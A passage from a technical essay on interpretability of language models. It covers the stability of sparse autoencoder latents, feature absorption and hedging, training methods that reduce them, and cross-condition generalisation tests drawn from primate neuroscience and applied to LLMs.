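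The meta-SAE result is weaker evidence about the network itself. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and as Shi and colleagues point out, the test used neither activations nor interventions. The meta-SAE is also trained to favor sparse descriptions, so the parts it finds needn't be the network's units either. GPT-2's later layers might well represent Einstein as a single unit, even if the direction for him is close to those for scientists and Germans.

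### What changes between training runs

If a dictionary simply revealed the network's units, retraining it from a different random seed should give the same latents. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues tried this with two dictionaries of 3,072 latents, and 94% of the latents in one had a match in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Bricken and colleagues ran a harder test by also retraining the language model. The median correlation between a latent's activations and those of its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

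Shi and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run, and found that the stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mainly responded to rare surface forms and had little effect individually, but together they occupied much the same low-dimensional subspace in every run. The latents in each run therefore captured the same information but divided it differently. When a broad latent splits into ten, the information in those ten may be real even though the boundaries between them are arbitrary.

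Agreement between runs doesn't show that the boundaries are real, because every run minimises the same loss. In the punctuation example, any successful run would have one latent per mark and none for punctuation in general. Agreement can also come from the procedure. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary design that appeared very stable because every run began from the same starting point. With independent starting points, its stability advantage disappeared.

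### When two latents count as the same feature

All these comparisons require deciding whether two latents match, and the answer can depend on which of their properties are compared. In the two language models that Bricken and colleagues trained, one pair of latents responded to the same abbreviations for the journal PLOS ONE, and their activations had a correlation of 0.98. But their effects on the vocabulary were negatively correlated. Both strongly predicted the full stop that follows the abbreviation, while their small effects on other tokens were mostly noise.

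Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish similarity in direction, in activation and in effect on the output. They prove that the first two can differ completely. Two latents can have the same direction and never be active together, or have directions at right angles and always be active together. For latents j and k with activations zⱼ and zₖ, they define the similarity in activation as

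ρ(j, k) = average of zⱼzₖ / √(average of zⱼ² × average of zₖ²)

This runs from 0, if the latents are never active together, to 1, if their activations are always proportional.

Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of the total squared activation in its dictionary. An optimal-transport calculation then moves all the weight from one dictionary to the other. Each unit of weight moved from latent j in the first to latent k in the second adds 2(1 − ρ) to a total that the calculation keeps small, and a further penalty spreads the weight out somewhat. The fraction of j's weight that goes to k measures how far k corresponds to j, so j can correspond to several latents rather than only its best match.

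Suppose a punctuation latent is active with strength 1 on every mark, and 64% of the marks are commas, 27% full stops and 9% question marks. If it splits perfectly into one latent for each type of mark, its similarity is √0.64 = 0.8 to the comma latent, √0.27 ≈ 0.52 to the full stop latent and √0.09 = 0.3 to the question mark latent. Matching each latent to its closest counterpart would identify punctuation with commas and miss the other two. In the ideal case, the transport method divides all of the punctuation latent's weight among the three, in shares of 64%, 27% and 9%. In a full dictionary the fractions are less clean, because the method must assign all of every latent's weight.

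The experiments compared seeds, not dictionary sizes, in four small language models. In one model, a latent from one run and a latent from another both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. The first latent therefore corresponds to about half of the second, so calling them either the same feature or different features would be misleading.

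Much of the disagreement between runs came from weak latents. In dictionaries with 3,072 or 6,144 latents, the weakest latents, which together held 10% of the weight, accounted for 28 to 40% of the total disagreement. The strongest, which held half of the weight, accounted for only 16 to 29%. This fits the finding that unstable latents have little effect individually.

Suvorikova and colleagues caution that these fractions depend on the text and the method's settings, and don't establish a common meaning or an equal effect on the output. When a latent splits, the method can show which narrower latents took over its activity, but not whether the network uses them in the same way.

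### Dictionaries with random directions

The claim that a dictionary's latents are the network's own units usually rests on scores for interpretability, concept detection and editing. Korznikov and colleagues undermined this evidence with the partly random dictionaries described earlier. Their results for one SAE design and one layer of Gemma-2-2B show how much each restriction matters.

| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing a fact |
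|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions within 0.8 cosine similarity of a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions within 0.95 of a random start | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on concept detection. The editing test checks, for example, whether changing some latents switches the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while its answer for the language spoken there remains French.

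In the row for 0.95, the detection and editing scores are only a little lower than at 0.8, although the component that can point anywhere is at most 0.31 instead of 0.6. This is a partial answer to the objection that a limit of 0.8 leaves the directions a lot of freedom. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that much of the detection score comes from the dictionary's size, since some of its 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance. So finding one clearly labelled latent for A and another for B in a wide dictionary is weak evidence that the network has separate units for them.

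The interpretability result is less damaging than it looks, because the score depends on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and the partly random version that nearly matched full training had a freely trained encoder. With the encoder fixed at random values, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Training evidently matters a great deal for finding latents that activate in a recognisable pattern, even if their decoder directions barely move.

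Across three layers in two models, fully trained dictionaries also explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on detection in 21 and on editing in 20. Shi and colleagues add that when Makelov and colleagues used a few latents to control GPT-2's choice between two names, a dictionary with fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones. In a model trained on chess games, dictionaries reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on an untrained copy of the model. This is strong evidence that dictionaries can recover information a network has learned, but it doesn't show that each latent is a unit of the network's computation.

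Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs. When a latent has its own supporting evidence, as the one for errors in code does, the case for it doesn't depend on average scores. The paper's baselines could also serve as a control for splitting. If widening a partly random dictionary splits a broad latent into the same labelled pieces, the split probably comes more from the text and the loss than from the network's own units.

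### Telling a split category from an unpacked bundle

In the punctuation example, the category and the accidental bundle differ only in what later layers do with the first coordinate. A researcher could estimate this common component by averaging the three narrow directions, then add it to the activations for an ordinary word. If it represents punctuation, the model's predictions should change as they do after any punctuation mark. Removing it from real examples should also make commas, full stops and question marks lose the same part of their effect. For cats, cars and poems, adding the common component should have little effect, or an effect that doesn't fit all three.

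Another test is to check new instances. If the first coordinate represents punctuation, semicolons should also have a high value on it, even though they weren't in the example. By contrast, we can't predict a fourth member of a bundle of cats, cars and poems.

The effects of narrow latents on the output can help show whether they share a role, even without an intervention. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a broad latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In a wider dictionary, a related latent for machine learning favours "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra favours "quotient" and "subgroup". All of these words are nouns that suit the topic, so the narrow latents have similar roles in different subjects. Latents split from a bundle of unrelated features should instead have effects as unrelated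 as their inputs. This comparison is easy in a model with one layer, where a latent acts almost directly on the output. In a deeper model, two latents can favour the same words directly but have different effects through later layers.

The results may also support a division not found in any dictionary. If the common component has the same effect for commas and full stops but none for question marks, then the broad latent combined a category containing the first two with an unrelated third, and neither one latent nor three would describe this correctly.

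## Feature absorption: when a general feature has holes

Widening a dictionary sometimes leaves a broad latent in place but stops it from activating on some of its instances, because narrower latents now represent them. This is called feature absorption. For example, a latent for bridges might activate on every bridge except the Golden Gate Bridge, which has its own latent. Someone who noticed the exception could easily conclude that the latent had never represented bridges in general.

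### The missing "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and studied it using the first letters of words. A first letter is only a surface property of a word, but it is unambiguous, so it is clear when a latent for words beginning with S should be active.

Their prompts contained a few solved examples, such as "mirth has the first letter: M", and ended with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". They used Gemma-2-2B and published dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they trained a probe on the activations at the word itself, then took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. For most letters, one or two latents clearly stood out.

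No dictionary identified letters as well as the probes did. In very sparse dictionaries, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words. In dictionaries with many active latents per token, they missed fewer words but gave more false positives.

One latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector of words that start with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and missed words and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", although the model can spell that word. Another latent, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", activated instead. The second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly as the main latent normally does, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction.

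To find out which latents the model relied on, Chanin and colleagues set each one to zero and measured the score for "S" minus the average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. Ablating the "short" latent without its component along the S probe had no significant effect. So the model's answer depended on the part of the "short" latent that pointed along the S direction.

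### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues turned this example into a measurement:

1. They find the main latent for a letter. If adding a second latent improves detection by more than 0.03 in F1, they include it too, which allows for ordinary splitting into "l" and "L", for example.
2. They collect the words on which all these latents are silent but the probe is right.
3. They estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on those words.
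4. A word counts as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words beginning with the letter that the probe classifies correctly. The measure is conservative because it ignores cases where two latents absorb the letter together or the main latent is only weakened. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it produces its answer, so ablations at the original word have little effect.

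Every dictionary tested showed absorption, including some trained for the study on two other small models. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries and varied a lot between letters.

Two later studies measured absorption rates in dictionaries of 65,536 latents trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Both used BatchTopK, a common design that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens instead of on each token. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) measured a rate of 0.49 with 40 active latents per token. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 0.19 with 100 active latents per token, using the same collection of training text.

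### Why training makes holes

Absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". The general feature is called the parent and the specific one the child. In a simple example, their directions w₁ and w₂ are orthogonal unit vectors. The parent occurs alone with probability 0.4, both occur with probability 0.1, and neither occurs with probability 0.5.

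A faithful dictionary has one latent along w₁ and one along w₂, while an absorbing dictionary replaces the second with one along (w₁ + w₂)/√2.

| Input | Probability | Faithful activations | Absorbing activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone, h = w₁ | 0.4 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Both, h = w₁ + w₂ | 0.1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Neither, h = 0 | 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Average number of active latents | | 0.6 | 0.5 |
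| Average sum of activations | | 0.6 | 0.54 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct h exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the dictionary with the hole. Top-k training also favors the hole, just as it favors splitting.

An ordinary encoder can produce the absorbing activations:

z₁ = ReLU((w₁ − w₂)·h)

z₂ = ReLU(√2 w₂·h)

The −w₂ in the first line switches the parent latent off when the child is present. The parent's decoder direction is still exactly w₁, so inspecting it wouldn't reveal the hole.

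Training can also reach full absorption gradually. Suppose the child latent takes over a fraction δ of the parent. When both features are present, the parent latent has an activation of 1 − δ and the child latent √(1 + δ²). Their sum falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, so each increase in δ lowers the penalty. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result without fixing the length of the decoder directions, and the penalty then falls slightly more.

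Here too, the loss does not depend on the later layers, so training creates the hole even if the network uses w₁ the same way for every instance. The general latent survives, unlike in the punctuation example, because it still fires on instances that have no latent of their own. A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, so it can have more holes.

A hole can also be partial, with the parent latent activating weakly instead of not at all. If the parent's strength varies, a child latent with a fixed direction can't always supply the right amount of it, so the parent latent makes up the difference. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial features of this kind. When the parent occurred at full strength, its latent activated at 1.00 if the parent was alone but only 0.22 if the child was also present. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75 with the child present, the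 parent latent did not activate. In another test, the parent was absent from 5% of the child's occurrences, and the parent latent's activation dropped only to 0.67 when both were present.

### Feature hedging, the opposite error

A dictionary can also be too narrow for both features. Suppose it has only one latent, along a direction of length one at an angle θ from w₁ towards w₂. With the same probabilities, the average squared error is

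0.3 − 0.2 cos 2θ − 0.1 sin 2θ

A latent exactly along w₁ has an error of 0.1. The error is smallest, at 0.076, when tan 2θ = 1/2, so θ is about 13 degrees and the latent's direction is roughly 0.97w₁ + 0.23w₂. The best single latent for the parent feature therefore contains some of the child feature.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this error and observed it in trained SAEs. In a test where the child was active in a fifth of the cases where the parent was, as here, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, close to the calculated 0.24. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because adding some of the child doesn't make the latent active more often.

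Hedging can occur even when neither feature implies the other. Suppose a network represents lying and disapproval of lying at right angles and uses them differently. In 5% of passages only lying is present, in another 5% only disapproval, and in another 5% both. A latent for lying alone misses every case of disapproval, for an average squared error of 0.1. A latent halfway between the two is exact when both are present and has an error of 0.5 when only one is, for an average of 0.05. The network has no feature common to lying and disapproval, though the halfway latent looks like one. This associative sharing comes from the dictionary. A strong enough penalty can help with this kind of correlation, because the mixed latent is active more often than a pure one, and it did help in Chanin and colleagues' tests.

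If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one can include a negative component of the other, and a stronger penalty doesn't prevent this.

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, along with a copy that had no new latents. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. So they measured how much the old directions had changed along the new ones, and subtracted the same measurement for random directions. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still occurred at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

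In one dictionary, a single added latent came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets. This shows that the method finds related latents but can't distinguish between two kinds of change. The old latent may have mixed two features that the network represents separately, or it may have been a reasonable average over the uses of "rel", one of which then got its own latent.

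The two errors leave different marks:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the loss responsible | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Features involved | One implies the other | Any that are correlated |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Usually worse | Usually better |
| Encoder of the affected latent | Subtracts the specific feature | Adds some of the other feature, or subtracts it if the two avoid each other |
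| Decoder of the affected latent | Unchanged | Changes in the same way as the encoder |
| Likely mistake about the latent | A real abstraction seems to have exceptions | Separate features seem to be one |

Absorption also affects the specific latent. Its decoder gains some of the general feature, while its encoder still detects only the specific one. Comparing a latent's encoder with its decoder can therefore help detect absorption, although the two can also differ for other reasons. A narrower dictionary has fewer holes but more mixtures, so no single width avoids both errors.

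### Training that keeps general features whole

Matryoshka SAEs contain several dictionaries of increasing size, each including all the latents of the smaller ones. Bussmann and colleagues train every dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own by minimizing the sum of all the dictionaries' reconstruction errors.

In the parent and child example, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent latent. If that latent has no hole, the inner dictionary misses w₂ when both features are present, for an average error of 0.1. If it has a hole, the inner dictionary misses w₁ + w₂, for an average error of 0.2. With λ = 0.1, the hole reduces the sparsity penalty by less than 0.02, so it no longer lowers the total loss.

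On Gemma-2-2B with 40 active latents per token, this reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. Explained variance fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. A model trained on children's stories provides a non-spelling example. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was not active on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female names was still active on "Lily".

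But an inner dictionary is narrow, so it hedges. In the example, its best direction is tilted 13 degrees towards the child feature. The smallest dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues used for Gemma had 2,048 latents, which is in the range where the hedging study found the most mixing.

Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues tested this in their hedging study by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, an SAE with a weight of 0.25 recovered the features almost perfectly. On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs that gave each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, but not all. The researchers don't expect one set of weights to suit every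 feature.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) introduced SAEs that assign each specific latent to a parent and allow it to be active only when the parent is. Each level must also improve on the reconstruction from the levels above it, and training periodically reassigns children that have stopped being active. On GPT-2 small, absorption was about as low as with Matryoshka SAEs and reconstruction was better, but an unusually large number of latents were never active. The parent rule also adds a risk, because a parent that is wrongly inactive keeps its children inactive too.

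Cao and colleagues treat a general latent as the parent of a specific one only if it is active whenever the specific one is, and both latents' directions align with a probe for the specific one's concept. The first condition alone can pick out false parents. In one of their dictionaries, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was active, but only weakly, on every token that activated a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent fails the alignment test for the political words. Another latent, with no clear meaning, was active on 20% of all tokens, so it looked like the parent of many others.

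Jin and colleagues keep a single dictionary but add a penalty on pairs of latents with similar directions. For each latent i, they find the latent j with the closest decoder direction and add a term proportional to

cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ) × (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

where ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over a batch, and negative cosines count as zero. They call this cross-sample consistency because it depends on activations across many inputs, whereas ordinary sparsity penalties treat each input separately.

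In the parent and child example, using averages instead of sums, the second factor is √0.5 + √0.1 = 1.02 for the faithful dictionary and √0.4 + √0.2 = 1.08 for the absorbing one. The faithful dictionary therefore scores better than the fully absorbing one, the reverse of the result under the ordinary penalty. However, the factor is smallest, at 1.00, when the child latent has absorbed one third of the parent. The cosine factor makes the faithful dictionary best overall, because its two directions are at right angles and so incur no penalty. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee is conditional, and report that the condition held for 88.1% of the absorbing pairs they checked.

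They compared four methods over five training runs each, on Gemma-2-2B with 100 active latents per token. The last column measures how well the model preserves its predictions when the reconstruction replaces its activations, with 1 meaning no change.

| Training method | Absorption rate | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 |
| BatchTopK with a penalty on similar directions only | 0.082 | 0.9615 |
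| Cross-sample consistency | 0.066 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 |

Consistency training reduces absorption by about two thirds without visibly worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka training reduces absorption further but makes reconstruction slightly worse. Consistency training's advantage over penalising similar directions alone is less certain, because the 95% intervals for the two results (0.082 and 0.066) overlap. The gap was larger in a single run on Llama-3-8B (0.098 against 0.041).

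Penalizing similar directions also relies on the assumption that similarity is usually a fault of the dictionary. If the network itself represents two distinct features along nearby directions, as some toy models did with co-occurring words, the penalty will push their latents away from the true directions. Jin and colleagues mention this risk.

Even without holes, a general latent may not be one of the network's own units. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) notes that Matryoshka latents vary between training runs. Martin-Linares and Ling retrained such a dictionary seven times, each time carrying over the encoder directions of a core set of latents, those that mattered most for the model's predictions. Only 197 of about 65,000 latents were in both of the last two core sets.

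### What silence can show

An earlier section suggested testing the "transit infrastructure" latent on a passage about a bus depot. If the latent doesn't activate, that one result doesn't refute the abstraction in the label, because the dictionary might have a latent for bus depots that also carries the general feature. In that case, we can't tell from the result how the network groups depots, bridges and tunnels.

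But absorption shouldn't be used to excuse every failed prediction, because it can be tested. If absorption is the reason the general latent is inactive, some narrower latent should be active, its decoder direction should contain part of the general direction, and removing that part should change the output in the way that removing the general latent does elsewhere. The "short" latent met all three conditions. If no latent meets them on the bus depot passage, the general latent's inactivity there is evidence against its label.

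A researcher can also look for the general feature in the whole reconstruction instead of in one latent. In the absorbing dictionary, the parent latent is inactive when both features are present, but the child latent contributes √2 × (w₁ + w₂)/√2 = w₁ + w₂. Projecting this onto w₁ gives 1, the same as when only the parent feature is present.

This explanation applies only to dictionaries. If the neuron for cats and cars doesn't fire on snakes, no neighbouring latent can have absorbed them, so the failure to fire is still evidence that the neuron doesn't represent sleekness.

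### Is the probe the right standard?

To say that a latent has a hole, we have to decide where it should have been active. Chanin and colleagues decide this with a probe trained on the correct letters, but such a probe can succeed even if the network has no general feature for a letter. Gemma may store each word's spelling separately, with no general S feature. In that case, the "short" latent would be accurate, and the "starts with S" latent would just be a convenient summary of many separate facts.

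Shi and colleagues rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence about features, and an intervention that changes behaviour much higher. The "short" experiment included such an intervention. A single direction, fitted to many words that begin with S, accounted for the latent's effect on the model's answer about "short". This is hard to explain if the network stores the spelling of "short" separately from that of other words.

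Chanin and colleagues also switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and activated the latent for another letter. With the best dictionaries for layers 7 to 9, this often changed the model's answer substantially, so the general latents affect the answer too. The answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others, as one would expect if specific latents still carried the letter for some words, though the experiment didn't test this explanation. The toy models provide evidence that doesn't depend on a probe, because their true features are known and comparing two dictionaries shows the hole at "Lily".

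The objection has more force against the reported rates. A cosine similarity of 0.025 is a very low threshold. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, cosine similarities between random directions have a standard deviation of about 0.021, so roughly one in nine would pass. Typical absorbing latents are well above this, at 0.05 to 0.15, and the ablation requirement excludes latents that don't affect the answer. But the ablation removes the whole latent, so it can show that the latent matters for the spelling without showing that the effect comes from the direction it shares with other S words. The more precise test, which separated the probe's direction from the rest of the latent, was done for "short".

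Chanin and colleagues also describe a version of the measurement that works in later layers. It replaces ablation with the share of the probe's direction that each latent supplies, so it relies much more on the probe. Jin and colleagues report absorption rates of up to 0.13 for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, where ablation should find almost none, so they presumably used a version without ablation. If so, a lower rate for one of the training methods they compare means better agreement with the probes. This comparison is still useful for first letters, because the correct answers are known and the early-layer interventions suggest that the model uses a shared direction. For a concept such as deception, people would have to choose the probe's training examples, and an apparent hole in the latent could be a mistake in the probe.

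## Whether a representation transfers to new contexts

A probe trained on a mixture of cases can succeed even if the network represents each case differently. Suppose a model reads about bridges and tunnels, some open to traffic and some closed, and a researcher wants to know whether it has one representation of "closed". A probe trained on both structures may succeed by combining two separate signals, one for closed bridges and one for closed tunnels. A stricter test is to train the probe only on bridges and try it on tunnels. Neuroscientists have a standard version of this test, and interpretability researchers have begun to apply it to language models.

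### One axis or two

Suppose each activation vector has three entries, and the third is 0 for a bridge and 1 for a tunnel. In one possible network, closing either structure adds 1 to the first entry, so bridges and tunnels share an axis for "closed". In another, closing a bridge raises the first entry and closing a tunnel raises the second, so each structure has its own axis for "closed".

| Input | Shared axis | Separate axes | Sum of the first two entries, in either network |
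|---|---|---|---|
| Open bridge | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Closed bridge | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Open tunnel | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Closed tunnel | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |

A decoder (the neuroscience term for a probe) trained on bridges learns the rule "closed if the first entry is above 0.5". With a shared axis, this rule also classifies every tunnel correctly. With separate axes, the first entry is 0 for all tunnels, so the decoder classifies them all as open. If half the tunnels are closed, its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

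Suppose that a unit in the next layer adds the first two entries. It is active on closed bridges and closed tunnels, and its activity is the same in both networks, so we can't tell them apart from its responses to these inputs. A cutoff of 0.5 on its activity identifies the closed structures of both kinds in both networks, so a transfer test has to use the whole activation vector rather than this unit alone.

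Failed transfer in one layer doesn't rule out a shared abstraction elsewhere in the network. If a layer represents "closed" along a separate axis in each context, the unit that adds those axes may form the shared representation, and later layers may read only that unit. The decoder would then fail to transfer in the layer with separate axes but succeed in the next.

### Monkeys and a hidden rule

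Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used such a test to define when a brain represents a variable in an abstract format. They train a decoder for the variable in some experimental conditions and test it in the others. They call its average accuracy over all choices of training conditions the cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). A variable counts as abstract only if its CCGP differs significantly from what the same conditions would give at random locations.

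Their second measure, the parallelism score, needs no decoder. It pairs each condition on one side of the variable with a condition on the other, and takes the direction from the first condition's average activation vector to the second's. The score is the average cosine similarity between these directions, using the pairing that gives the highest average. In the example, the score is 1 if closing a bridge and closing a tunnel move the activations in the same direction along a shared axis, and 0 if they move them along separate axes at right angles to each other.

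The measures usually agree, but not always. Suppose the axis is shared, but the first entry is 1 higher for tunnels than for bridges, so that it is 1 for an open tunnel and 2 for a closed one. The parallelism score is still 1, but the decoder trained on bridges classifies every tunnel as closed. A measure that only tests whether closed tunnels score higher than open ones would still detect the shared axis.

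In the experiment, two monkeys saw one of four images on each trial and had to either release a button or keep holding it. The correct action for each image depended on which of two sets of rules was in force. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules switched without warning and the correct action reversed for all four images. After a switch, the monkeys usually got the first image wrong, but they did better than chance on the other images the first time they saw them under the new rules, so they had evidently learned that the correct actions for all the images change together.

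Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. The rules, the action and the reward combine into eight conditions, which can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways. Ordinary decoders, trained on activity from all eight conditions just before an image appeared, could distinguish the groups in most of the 35 divisions, including many with no meaning in the task. Very few divisions had a CCGP above chance. The highest scores were for the rules and the previous reward in all three areas, and for the previous action in the two prefrontal areas.

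After the image appeared, an ordinary decoder could still identify the rules from activity in one prefrontal area with an accuracy of about 0.9. But cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) was at chance, so the way the area represented the rules did not carry over to new conditions.

The monkeys' mistakes are some evidence that the geometry matters for behaviour. CCGP for the rules was lower on error trials in all three areas, by 0.07 to 0.11, while the drop in ordinary decoding accuracy was not statistically significant. The contrast is weaker than this suggests, because decoding accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.07 on average, nearly as much as CCGP in two of the areas, and its estimates were about three times as uncertain.

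A small artificial network provides a clearer check of the transfer test, because we know which variables it was trained to report. Bernardi and colleagues trained it on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether a digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Ordinary decoders could recover all 35 divisions of the digits from its last hidden layer almost perfectly, but only the two that the network was trained to report had a CCGP above chance.

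Learning can also turn separate axes into a shared one. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, monkeys learned a task with two pairs of colours, where the colour in each pair indicated the context. Early in learning, a neuron's context preference for one pair did not predict its preference for the other (correlation −0.15, not significant). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair worked on the other.

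### Mixed selectivity

Few of the neurons that Bernardi and colleagues recorded responded to only one variable. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) describes similar neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which respond to mixtures of task variables. Some of this mixing is linear, meaning that the response is a weighted sum of the variables. This linear mixing is the rotation from the first section, and it doesn't affect transfer, because a linear decoder can find an axis at any angle.

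Nonlinear mixing makes a response depend on the combination of variables. To see why a brain or network might need it, take two of the monkeys' images and let s be 0 for one and 1 for the other. Let c be 0 under one set of rules and 1 under the other. Suppose the correct action is to release the button when exactly one of s and c is 1, and hold it otherwise. A linear readout, a·s + b·c + d, has to be high for release and low for hold.

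| s | c | Action | as + bc + d | s + c − 2sc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Hold | d | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Release | a + d | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Release | b + d | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Hold | a + b + d | 0 |

The two "release" values add up to a + b + 2d, and so do the two "hold" values, so the "release" values can't both be higher than the "hold" values. No linear readout of s and c can therefore choose the right action in all four cases. With a third neuron whose activity is sc, a linear readout can, as the last column shows.

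The third neuron's activity depends on both the image and the rules because it combines s and c, which already have a neuron each. An observer might well call it polysemantic, since images and rules have nothing obvious in common. But this differs from incidental sharing, such as when "cat" and "car" share a neuron, because in that case the network would do at least as well with a neuron for each. The third neuron also doesn't represent an abstraction that covers both images and rules.

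Ablation could help tell these cases apart. Without the third neuron, the readout is s + c, which is wrong only in the last row of the table. Ablating the neuron for cats and cars should instead impair recognition of cats and of cars, whether or not they occur together.

If mixing gives every combination of variables its own arbitrary pattern of activity, a linear readout can learn any division of the conditions, but nothing it learns about one condition applies to another. A small amount of mixing mostly avoids this problem. Suppose the third neuron's activity is only 0.2sc. Changing the image then moves the activity by (1, 0, 0) under one set of rules and (1, 0, 0.2) under the other. These directions have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a decoder for the image transfers easily, and s + c − 10 × 0.2sc still gives the right action. However, the factor of 10 also amplifies noise, which limits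 how weak the mixing can be.

The monkeys' brains seem to have had both properties, since a few variables transferred and nearly all 35 divisions could be decoded. A population of neurons can therefore represent an abstraction even when hardly any of its neurons appear to represent just one thing.

### Inferring a rule from text

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) turns the button task into text. Each line contains one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", a response (left or right) and a payment. The model sees all the previous lines and the next word, and must predict the correct response. From time to time, the correct response reverses for all four words. After a single surprising payment for one word, a model that has inferred the hidden rule can change its responses to the other three.

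They ran 30 sessions with each of 11 Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a session as showing inference if the model, after seeing one word following each switch, responded correctly to the next new word significantly more often than chance. Only 16.2% of sessions met this criterion. The table gives the average scores for the hidden rule in the sessions that didn't meet it and in those that did.

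| Measure for the hidden rule | Before the new word, no inference | Before the new word, inference | After the new word, no inference | After the new word, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| CCGP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Parallelism score | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

All the scores were higher in sessions with inference. A decoder trained on some of the made-up words and tested on others also did better, at 0.85 compared with 0.75. As in the monkeys, the rule was harder to transfer once the model had to combine it with a particular word. The largest differences were in the higher layers.

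However, the comparison pools sessions from different models. Larger models showed inference much more often, and the rule was also easier to decode from them. So the sessions with inference come disproportionately from large models, which may differ from small ones in many other ways. Comparing sessions within each model would address this.

Zeng and Wang's training experiments avoid the problem because they compare each model with an altered version of itself. One experiment trained the models to predict the responses and payments in task sessions that used different made-up words. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, CCGP from 0.59 to 0.67, and the parallelism score from 0.48 to 0.64. The training didn't directly target parallel directions, so learning the task was enough to make the directions more parallel.

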